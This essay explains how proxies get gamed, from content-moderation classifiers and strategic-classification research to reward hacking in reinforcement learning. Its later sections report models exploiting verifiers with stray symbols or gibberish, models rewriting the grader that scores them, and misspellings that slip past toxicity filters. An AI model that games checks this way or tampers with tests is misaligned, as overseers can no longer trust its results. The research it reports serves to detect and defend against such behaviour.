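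Suppose that 5% of edits are vandalism. In 100,000 edits, the stricter setting would reverse 2,000 bad edits and 95 good ones, a precision of about 95%. The looser setting would catch 750 more bad edits but also reverse about 143 more good ones. If only one edit in a thousand were vandalism, the stricter setting's precision would drop to about 29% for the same bot. A platform therefore can't assume that a classifier will be as precise on its own site as it was on another site, or on test data in which half the examples are violations.

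### Meta's change of policy in January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced that the company would accept more missed violations in exchange for fewer wrong removals. He said Meta's filters, which had scanned for violations of any policy, would now focus on illegal content and serious violations, and that the company would act on lesser ones only after a user reported them. Meta would also tune the filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (2025).

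Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) said that enforcement mistakes in the US had fallen by half. Meta was also removing much less content. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025), Meta took down 3.4 million Facebook posts for hateful content that quarter, the fewest since 2018, and spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million.

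SMEX, a digital rights organization, objected that mistakes had fallen partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. This is a good objection, because the number of mistakes can fall without decisions becoming more accurate. If a company goes from removing 1,000 posts, 150 of them wrongly, to removing 500, 75 of them wrongly, it halves its mistakes, but its precision is still 85%.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to the changes the company had made to reduce mistakes.

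Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published in December 2025, gave the company's first global precision figures. More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. These figures are compatible because Meta removes less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people post. The precision figures are more informative for someone whose post was just removed, because they mean that about one removal in ten is a mistake.

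Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports that Meta counted at least 36.5 million enforcement mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram for the quarter, or more than 570,000 a day across both platforms.

Meta estimates precision by having people recheck a sample of removed posts. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may review the same post, with a third to settle disagreements. The estimate covers decisions by human reviewers as well as by software, so it doesn't measure the classifiers alone.

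A platform-wide average can also hide Meta's poor performance on one policy. Suppose Meta removed 300 million pieces of spam with a precision of 92%, and 5 million other posts with a precision of 60%. The overall precision would be 91.5%, even though two in five of the non-spam removals were wrong. Meta's *False Positive Volume* notes that policies differ greatly in volume, and describes measuring precision for smaller parts of the platform before adding up the mistakes.

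By the end of June 2026, precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions that a bug more than doubled wrong removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

A better classifier can reduce wrong removals without missing more violations, and Meta says newer AI models are doing this. In an early test described in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta chose which tests to publish, so the gains may be smaller for its other policies. Meta also credits language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026.

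### What a platform can tell the user

Word filters allow the most useful explanations, because the platform knows exactly which word or pattern matched. A moderator can set up AutoModerator to post a reply that names the match. When Wikipedia's edit filters block an edit, they tell the editor immediately and offer a way to report a mistake. Someone whose innocent sentence contained a forbidden word can then rephrase it within seconds, but an abusive user can do the same, so platforms often keep their word lists secret.

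With a hash match, the platform can identify the list entry that an image matched, and staff can look up who added it and when. That would have been enough to resolve the case of the Colombian cartoon. But the match shows only that someone once judged the image to be a violation, and the reason for that judgment may not be on record.

A classifier produces a score, but the reason for the score may be unclear. Discourse, a program for running online forums, has a plugin that checks posts with the classifier Perspective and shows the author a notice if a post seems toxic. The author then has to guess which words caused the notice. A classifier's developers may not know the reason either. When a volunteer complained about good edits that the bot ClueBot NG had reversed, a developer replied in Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) that most such edits resembled vandalism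 in some way. The developer attributed the few that did not to the bot's core neural network and expected them to become rare with more data.

A platform can try to name the rule that a post broke, but this is harder than detecting a violation. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gave small models comments from large Reddit communities and asked which rule, if any, each comment had broken. The best model did not flag 87.6% of acceptable comments, but it named the right rule for only 28.7% of violations. The average of the two is 58.2%, not far above the 50% that a program would get by never flagging anything. When the same model chose from all of a community's rules instead of a short list of likely ones, it named the right rule for 43.9% of violations but wrongly flagged 36.8% of acceptable comments. Notices based on these answers would often lead users to appeal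 over a rule they had not broken.

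## How people game rules and classifiers

Some platforms hide their word lists for the same reason Google keeps its spam scores secret. People who know what raises a score will do that thing whether or not they deserve the score, so a rule is easier to game once it is published. If this is right, learned proxies have an advantage over hand-built ones, because they are hard to interpret even when published.

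*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites good evidence from government programs that people game published rules. After local officials in Colombia learned the formula that decided who could receive a benefit, manipulation reached an amount equal to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen TVs to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently because the question suggested that a TV might count against them. So people can sometimes game a proxy when they know only one of its inputs.

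### The cost of changing a feature

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a classifier that accepts or rejects people. "Contestant", who represents those people, can then change their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so a rejected person makes a change only if it leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury wants its decisions to match what people deserved before they changed anything.

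"Strategic Classification" uses school admissions as an example. The number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who know this can fill an attic with unread books.

Suppose a school gives applicants one point for every 20 books at home and one for every 10 marks on an exam, and admits anyone with 10 points. Each family values a place at $200. Twenty secondhand books cost $60, while a family would pay $300 to avoid the studying needed for another 10 marks. Nobody studies for an extra point, because the burden outweighs the value of a place. But a family can buy 60 books, worth three points, for $180, so everyone who starts with at least 7 points gets in.

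The school could raise its threshold to 13. A family with 10 points would buy three more and get in, while a family with 9 would give up because the four it needed would cost $240. The school would be admitting the right children again, but many of their parents would have to buy books that nobody reads. The higher threshold would also work only if every family faced the same costs and valued a place about equally. A family that started with 4 points but valued a place at $600 could buy nine more and get in.

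The school could also give books less weight. At one point per 40 books, a point costs $120, and a family that values a place at $200 will buy only one point. But books did help predict which children would do well, and the school would now make less use of them.

Finding the best rule can be hard even for a designer who knows all the costs. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases where each set of features has a fixed cost, regardless of how a person arrived at it. For general costs, they prove that getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result, under a related conjecture, for the easier task of finding a classifier that no small change would improve.

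### Gaming and improvement

In this model, Jury tries to judge people as they were originally, so it counts as a mistake when a child studies and then passes, though a real school would welcome that. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan object that treating all effort to raise a score as gaming misses "an important subtlety", since some of that effort is self-improvement. They work out when a rule can steer people toward the kinds of effort its designer values. *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025) explains that a weighted sum of features can do this if the designer chooses suitable weights.

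Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming as socially undesirable behavior that gets people outcomes they don't deserve. Under this definition, someone who uses information about a rule to become better qualified isn't gaming it. Neither is someone who avoids an unjustified rejection, such as a forum user who rewords an innocent sentence to get past a word filter.

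Whether disclosing a rule does harm therefore depends on which ways of raising the score are easiest. A driving examiner can announce that the test includes parallel parking, because the easiest way to pass that part is to learn to park. In the school example, if studying for 10 more marks cost families only $40, they would choose it over spending $60 on books, and the school would gain by publishing its rule.

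*Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can either improve, which is hard but certain to work, or manipulate their features, which is easier but might fail. Those just below the threshold choose manipulation. If improvement is easy enough, people further below choose to improve. Moving the threshold changes who chooses each option, but the general pattern depends only on how hard and how effective the options are. This suggests that a school worried about unread books might achieve more by offering free tutoring than by raising the threshold.

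### The experiment in Kenya

Most of this work is theoretical, but Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested it on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow from lenders who judge applicants by their phone use, recorded through an app. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded similar data and paid participants according to what it predicted about them.

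In some weeks, participants were paid the same whatever they did, which showed their normal behavior. In others, the app rewarded a single action, offering for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to estimate how costly each action was to change. In their model, the cost of changing an action by d units is ½cd², where c is larger for actions that are harder to change. The next unit then costs about cd, and a person who earns β per unit stops when cd = β. The total change is

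d = β / c.

The estimate of c was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A reward of one cent per action should therefore lead a typical person to send about 29 more texts a week but make only two more calls.

In the last stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people whose phone use resembled, for instance, a high earner's. The researchers compared two kinds of rule, each a weighted sum of at most three features. The standard rule used the weights that best fitted normal behavior, while the robust rule used those that should work best after people responded to them. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because high earners sent fewer. By the formula above, this would lead people to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule cut the penalty to 0.107 cents, which should reduce texts by only three a week.

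Some participants learned only what the app was trying to guess. Others were also given the rule in plain language and a calculator for trying out different behavior. The table shows the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error, in dollars) across all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | 3.78 | 4.64 |
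| Robust rule | 3.71 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. Disclosing the robust rule instead would result in an error only 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule's, though that figure is uncertain (standard error of 4.2 percentage points). When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule was clearly better than the standard one. For the income rule alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

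Hiding the rule confused people. When participants could see it, 75.4% of the estimated changes in behavior were in the direction it rewarded, compared with 38.5% when they couldn't. People trying to look like high earners seem to have made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, though neither change was statistically significant.

The experiment has important limits. Even without gaming, normal phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The researchers also never gave anyone a secret rule for a characteristic after showing them a disclosed one, to keep people from using what they had learned, whereas real borrowers can share what they learn for years. The 2020 version of the paper treats the measured loss from disclosure as an upper bound, because a rule that starts out secret may not stay that way.

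### When secrecy hurts the decision-maker

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, study a company that builds a classifier to withstand gaming and then keeps it secret. The secrecy can backfire. The school's threshold of 13 works because families with 10 points know to buy three more. If the school hides the threshold, a family that guesses 12 buys only two points, and its qualified child is rejected. A family that guesses 14 decides a place is too expensive and doesn't try.

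Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting increase in errors the price of opacity. They prove that secrecy must increase errors if the share of people whose outcome it changes is more than twice the disclosed classifier's error rate. Suppose the disclosed classifier is wrong about 5% of applicants, and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%. At most 5% can be old mistakes corrected, so at least 7% are new mistakes. In their model, everyone whose outcome changes is rejected under secrecy but would have been accepted under disclosure.

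They then simulated gaming on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper. Applicants learned about the secret classifier by seeing its decisions on other people. When they saw only a few cases, secrecy raised the lender's error rate by about nine percentage points, and the lender turned down roughly half of qualified applicants. With 4,096 cases each, far more than a real applicant would see, the increase was still about four points. Secrecy would most hurt applicants who know few other borrowers.

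*Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020) also finds that a company gains by disclosing its algorithm under a broad set of conditions. Disclosure can even make predictions more accurate. As Björkegren and colleagues describe, one way this could happen is if the people a company wants find a feature easier to change than others do. If an employer announces that it favors programmers with a personal website, good programmers can build one in an evening, and a website becomes better evidence of skill.

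The results from Kenya don't fit the argument that secrecy backfires. The robust rule had a lower error when it was secret ($3.71) than when it was disclosed ($4.13), probably because payments rose gradually with the score. A participant who misjudged the rule earned a little less, whereas a loan applicant who falls just short of a threshold gets nothing. The theory also assumes that the company expects everyone to know the rule exactly, but a company with a good idea of what applicants believe could allow for their mistakes.

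### Gaming a classifier without reading it

Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a swindler who spent several months studying how a digital lender approved loans, using 30 SIM cards to generate data. He learned enough from the lender's decisions, without needing to see its model, to take $30,000 in one day and disappear.

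The same method works on text classifiers. When the toxicity classifier Perspective was new, anyone could type a phrase into a demonstration page and immediately see its score. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) reported that small changes in spelling or punctuation could greatly lower an abusive comment's score while leaving it easy to read. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) found that misspellings modeled on ones people use still fooled Perspective and other commercial classifiers, and that spelling correctors were only a partial defense.

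These results are too old to show how easily people can fool the classifiers of 2026, and current language models probably handle odd spelling much better. But the method doesn't depend on any particular weakness. Anyone who can submit many versions of a text and see which ones get through can keep searching for weaknesses. Training a language model involves a similar search on a huge scale, with the reward as feedback.

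A complex classifier may be easier to game than a simple one. To get around a word list, someone has to avoid the listed words, and moderators can add new spellings as they notice them. A neural network also responds to details that no human reader would care about, so there are more things to try, and its engineers can't list them in advance. Opacity therefore protects a classifier best when outsiders can't see the results or get few attempts, as with a borrower who applies once a year and learns little from a rejection.

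### What protects a proxy

The best protection is to rely on features that are hard to fake. Content farms did well in Google's results partly because an article cost 50 cents. Designers can drop easily faked features, but Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that this can discard useful information and that giving such features less weight usually works better. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) reach a similar conclusion in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, and recommend judging each possible set of weights by how well it would predict after people had responded to it.

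This requires some idea of how hard each feature is to fake, which a company can't always find out by experiment. Björkegren and colleagues also asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. Their guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. Even so, in simulations, rules based on the guesses did substantially better than the standard rule at predicting income and about equally well at predicting intelligence. An engineer's rough judgment about which signals are easy to fake is probably worth including.

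Companies more often respond to gaming by retraining the model on recent data, but retraining can bring the gaming back. Once the school gives books less weight, families stop buying them, and books predict success again in the next year's data. Retraining then raises the weight on books, and families go back to buying them. In one simulation, which Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how bad this can get, a retrained rule kept switching between high and low weights on the easily faked feature and never settled. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining did nearly as well as the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse.

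Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, point out that when people can game a feature, a designer does better by committing to a lower weight on it than the latest data seem to justify. An engineer who sets the weight by hand can easily do this by leaving it alone, but with a learned proxy, someone has to build that commitment into the training.

Keeping rules secret can slow gaming, as it did in Kenya, but it also prevents honest people from learning how they are judged. Cofone and Strandburg argue that companies use the threat of gaming to avoid scrutiny of bad decisions, and that disclosure can be partial. For example, a lender could publish how often it wrongly rejects applicants from different groups without helping swindlers get loans.

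Complexity helps when it makes a feature harder to fake. In Kenya, people found it easy to send more texts but much harder to change how much their texting varied from day to day. Making the model more complex doesn't make its features harder to fake. Perspective was far too complicated for anyone to read, but people could still easily fool it by changing the spelling of a word.

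## How models in training game rule-based checks and learned judges

People who wanted to get an insult past Perspective had to think of a misspelling it would miss. Reinforcement learning can find such weaknesses without anybody looking for them, because the training algorithm tries a huge number of behaviors and reinforces the ones that score well. OpenAI ran into this early, first with a hand-built reward and then with a learned one.

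The hand-built reward came from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company trained a program to earn these points, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets every time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the program scored 20% more than human players.

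DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, which guides a learner toward a distant goal by rewarding steps along the way. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that the reward is the change in some quantity, such as the boat's distance along the course. A boat that goes in a circle then loses as much reward as it gains, so circling earns nothing.

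OpenAI trained a simulated robot to grasp objects, using a reward learned from human judgments. People watched video clips of the robot's attempts and picked the better ones. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

Reading the boat's scoring rule would have revealed the problem, because it gave no points for finishing. The robot's reward model contained no written rule that someone could check in the same way. It had also learned the judges' opinions correctly, but those opinions were wrong, so a more accurate reward model wouldn't have helped.

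### How far to push a learned reward

Optimizing against a reward model usually improves a language model's answers at first. Past some point, the reward model's scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimization. Measuring this would take many human judgments, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the paper trained smaller reward models on those labels. It then optimized against the smaller models and used the gold model to score the results.

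They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's answers have moved from the starting model's. It is the average, over the answers the new model gives, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If the new model always gives an answer that the starting model gave one time in 100, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6.

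The simplest case is best-of-n, in which the reward model picks one of n answers. The KL divergence is then ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the results fitted the formula

true reward = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and "true" means according to the gold model. Zero is the starting model's average. The number a sets how fast answers improve at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors take over. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and is back to zero when d is 10. The table compares this with a worse reward model for which b = 0.25.

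| d | Answers to choose from | True reward, b = 0.1 | True reward, b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 150 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 24 million | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 | −1.25 |

In practice, best-of-n would never over-optimize the better reward model, because nobody will generate 200 billion answers to one question. With the worse one, it is best to stop at about 150 answers. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and tested it on up to 60,000, where d is about 3.2.

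Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, d(a − b ln d). Both the improvement and the decline took much more KL divergence from the starting model. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model worked much like stopping early. It didn't produce better answers at a given KL divergence, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

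The decline also means that the reward models' errors weren't the mild, bell-curve kind, with which choosing higher scores keeps improving the expected result.

Later work supports the general pattern and changes some details. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) treats ln n − (n − 1)/n as an upper bound on the KL divergence, so the table may overstate d. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and found that performance grows roughly as

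√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. More optimization stops helping once K passes roughly ln M, and more data raises that ceiling very slowly. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises √(ln M) from 3.4 to 3.7. This law levels off where the older formula turns down, so the two agree that optimization stops paying but not on how much harm follows.

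Both experiments used a model as the gold standard. If that model shared a weakness with the smaller reward models, answers that exploited the weakness would have counted as real improvements.

### Why DeepSeek used rules for reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to avoid this problem when it trained its reasoning model R1. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward for math, programming and logic problems was the sum of the scores from two hand-built checks. One checked whether the answer was correct by comparing a math answer with the known solution or running a program against prepared tests. The other checked whether the model had put its reasoning between the required markers.

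DeepSeek didn't use neural reward models on these tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. The rules remained effective over a long training run. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps using only these rules, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

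But the rules didn't check whether people could follow the reasoning, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a third hand-built reward, the share of words in the reasoning that were in the right language. This made the language consistent but slightly reduced performance. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people preferred the result.

For requests such as writing, where no rule can decide what is good, DeepSeek did use reward models. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, after its model V3 had compared each pair four times in random order. To prevent a bias toward length, it kept the preferred and rejected answers about equally long overall. It trained another for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe.

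DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage because it had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. During that stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge general answers, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Its AIME accuracy also rose slightly, so the short period of optimization against reward models did no obvious damage.

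The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the Nature version of the paper, charts a training run of about 700 steps. The score from the helpfulness model rose while the language model got worse at programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. This is good evidence that training on helpfulness can weaken other abilities. However, DeepSeek hadn't built the helpfulness model to check programs, so the chart doesn't show how reliable a learned judge of correctness would be during training.

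### Rule-based and learned verifiers on math problems

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared hand-written programs and learned judges (language models) that check math answers against an answer key. They first had OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which of 8,000 answers to questions from four math datasets matched the key. On a sample of 1,000 answers, its decisions agreed closely with those of two people.

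Three widely used rule-based verifiers had a precision of about 99% or more on answers from a strong reasoning model, so an answer they accepted was almost certainly right. But their average recall was only 86%, meaning they rejected 14% of correct answers. One rejected answer was 45°, where the answer key had π/4. The verifiers missed more correct answers as the models got stronger, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers can take more forms. On a set of general science questions, one verifier recognized only 47% of the correct answers.

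Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid, in which a language model rechecks only the answers that the rules reject. They used it to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. Training with rules alone raised its average accuracy on six math benchmarks from 41.0% to 55.0%, while training with the hybrid raised it to 57.3%. The rechecking model, an off-the-shelf one with 1.5 billion parameters, made training take 25.7% longer. On the science questions, where the rules missed more, the hybrid beat rules alone by 3.6 points.

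To improve the results further, the researchers fine-tuned the rechecking model on about 20,000 examples. Among answers that the rules had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. Training with the fine-tuned model seemed normal for about 450 steps. Then the rewards rose sharply, while GPT-4o's scores for the answers of the model being trained eventually fell steeply. The best version from this run averaged 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone, and the run later collapsed.

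The model had learned to answer with a single character such as "{" or with a long string of gibberish. In one example, the correct answer was 0.3 and the model answered "{". The learned verifier wrote that the bracket was a set containing 0.3 and was therefore equivalent to the correct answer. The rules had correctly rejected these answers, but a hybrid sends every answer the rules reject to the learned verifier, so any wrong answer that the learned verifier accepts can pass.

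The researchers then deliberately attacked a range of verifiers, using 471 problems and 13 kinds of trick. The table shows how often (in percent) four of the tricks got a wrong answer accepted by the three learned verifiers whose training runs are described here.

| Verifier | Stray symbols | Gibberish | Misleading opening | Instructions to the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf model | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.7 | 5.3 |
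| Same model, fine-tuned | 29.5 | 10.6 | 35.0 | 16.1 |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Some learned verifiers are very hard to fool. The smaller xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, did about as well as the larger one. When Huang and colleagues used the larger one in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the run didn't collapse. They suggest that xVerify is robust because it gives its verdict directly, while the others first write out some reasoning, which a trick can cause to go wrong. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out that differences in the verifiers' training data explain the result instead.

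Using a larger model helped less reliably. The attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time on average against a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, but 12.0% of the time against a math-specialized model of the same size.

It is less clear why the model learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier but not the off-the-shelf one, which accepted stray symbols almost as often and gibberish twice as often. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model was too weak to find the off-the-shelf verifier's flaws. Yet the same model found very similar tricks when trained with the fine-tuned verifier. Chance may have played a part, since training can reinforce a trick only after it appears in the model's answers. If so, a run without reward hacking is only weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

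These experiments used one small model and mostly questions with short answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) finds that a strong learned verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. For numerical answers like those in math competitions, rules and learned verifiers gave similar results.

### Why some errors grow during training

A rule that rejects 14% of correct answers often does no more harm in training than a judge that occasionally accepts a bracket. Suppose a model writes eight wrong answers to a hard question and the judge accepts one of them, "{". DeepSeek's training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The average is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the bracket gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. The update makes brackets more likely, so perhaps two of the next eight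 answers are brackets.

If the verifier had accepted one of the eight at random, the update would have favored a different wrong answer each time, and the model would not have learned to prefer any one of them. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that whether a verifier's errors are random or consistent matters more than how often it is wrong.

For random errors, they use a simple measure of how much signal remains:

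J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected).

J is also the difference between the average reward of a correct answer and that of a wrong one. In one comparison on the same math test, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. If these errors were random, training with the language model would still move in the right direction, but more slowly. One experiment reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, and the model still reached 72.0% on a math test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Errors did much more harm in other setups, and a model from a different family collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were wrong.

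Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues planted faults in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound checker. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a fault that worked only half the time, because the extra reward was too small.

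Accidental faults can have the same effect. Some language models used as judges accept an answer that only looks like the start of reasoning, and in one training run 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on the same math data collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which took over within about 170 steps.

Rules can therefore make more mistakes and still be the safer reward, provided that they mostly err by rejecting good answers. However, the model learns nothing useful from these rejections and can pick up odd habits. In one experiment, a model began answering in Chinese because the checker rejected English.

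### Software tests as rewards

Running a program against tests gives a definite pass or fail, but only on the cases that somebody wrote down. When researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, to about 80 times as many, models' pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%, because many programs that had passed the original tests were incorrect.

The same weakness affects tests taken from real software projects. According to Gupta and Joshi, an automated attacker found incorrect fixes that passed the tests for 28.5% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs. Because the attacker was searching for such fixes, this figure doesn't show how many a model would find in ordinary training.

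Models don't always learn to exploit gaps in the tests used to train them. According to the review, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models using an ordinary set of incomplete tests. The rewards overstated how good the programs were, but the overstatement didn't grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on separate tests was no worse. The incorrect programs that passed apparently shared no simple feature that training could reinforce.

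The results are worse when a model can change the program that grades it. Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models in a setting that allowed this, and two learned to do it. They also tried first training six models on another model's work, only 1.2% of which contained such cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. In a separate experiment, a small Microsoft model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solved just 1.2% of the problems. Its attempts to cheat failed at first and became rarer, but later began to succeed. The review reports that this pattern is most likely when honest attempts seldom earn a reward.

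A model can also get past a check without tampering with the grader. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models logic puzzles in which they had to find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". The checker tested only whether the rule gave the right direction for each train in the puzzle. Some models just listed which individual trains went east, which passed the check but stated no rule. GPT-5 and Olmo3, which were trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks, did this, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which lacked such training, did not. One model did it on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.

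The comparison doesn't prove that the training caused the shortcut, since these models differ in many other ways. But the researchers also describe this kind of verifier producing the shortcut in training, and a stricter verifier removed it. The stricter verifier tests a submitted rule on a logically identical version of the puzzle with different names, where a real rule still works but a list of trains fails.

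Researchers disagree about how much of this hacking comes from reinforcement learning rather than the starting model. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes two accounts. In one, reinforcement learning is robust to a verifier's false acceptances, and any hacking was already present in the starting model. In the other, training actively amplifies hacking, even from a trace of it. Khalifa and colleagues' results partly fit both. The two models that learned to cheat without any examples count against the first account. The six that didn't, and the effect of a few bad examples, show that the starting point matters a great deal.

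### Gaps in a rule and blind spots in a judge

Rules and learned judges both accept wrong answers, but usually for different reasons. A rule has a gap when it omits something its designers wanted. CoastRunners gave no points for finishing, and Helff and colleagues' checker didn't test whether a submission was general. Both rules worked exactly as written. Someone who reads such a rule and asks what else an answer should do has a fair chance of finding the gap before training starts.

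A judge has a blind spot when it fails at the check it is supposed to make. The fine-tuned verifier only had to check whether two answers were equal, and it marked a bracket as equal to 0.3. Its instructions had no gap, since they covered exactly that check. People can find a blind spot only by trying inputs, and they may not think to try a bracket.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly associates rule-based checks with explicit gaming of the rules, and language models used as judges with exploits that depend on meaning, such as flattery, self-praise and unnecessary length. The exploits that depend on meaning are harder to detect because a flattering answer can also be a good one.

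Once someone finds a gap in a rule-based check, they can usually close it by adding a condition, and they can tell what the condition will do. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, stricter graders for AI agents cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the agents' success at their tasks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes searching for gaps before any model trains on the verifier, by feeding it many strange inputs. This can expose, for example, a checker that accepts a program for printing the right words even if the program doesn't do its task.

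Retraining a judge on the tricks that fooled it also helps, but new tricks can still fool it. In an experiment covered by the review, such retraining cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42, and the collapses they had caused no longer occurred. A fresh search then found new tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied judges that apply written criteria and found that using a stronger one doesn't fully solve the problem either.

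The line between rule-based checks and learned judges isn't perfectly sharp. Rules can contain plain mistakes. For example, one math checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Even a formal proof checker has something like a gap. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written, but somebody still has to make sure the statement expresses the intended problem.

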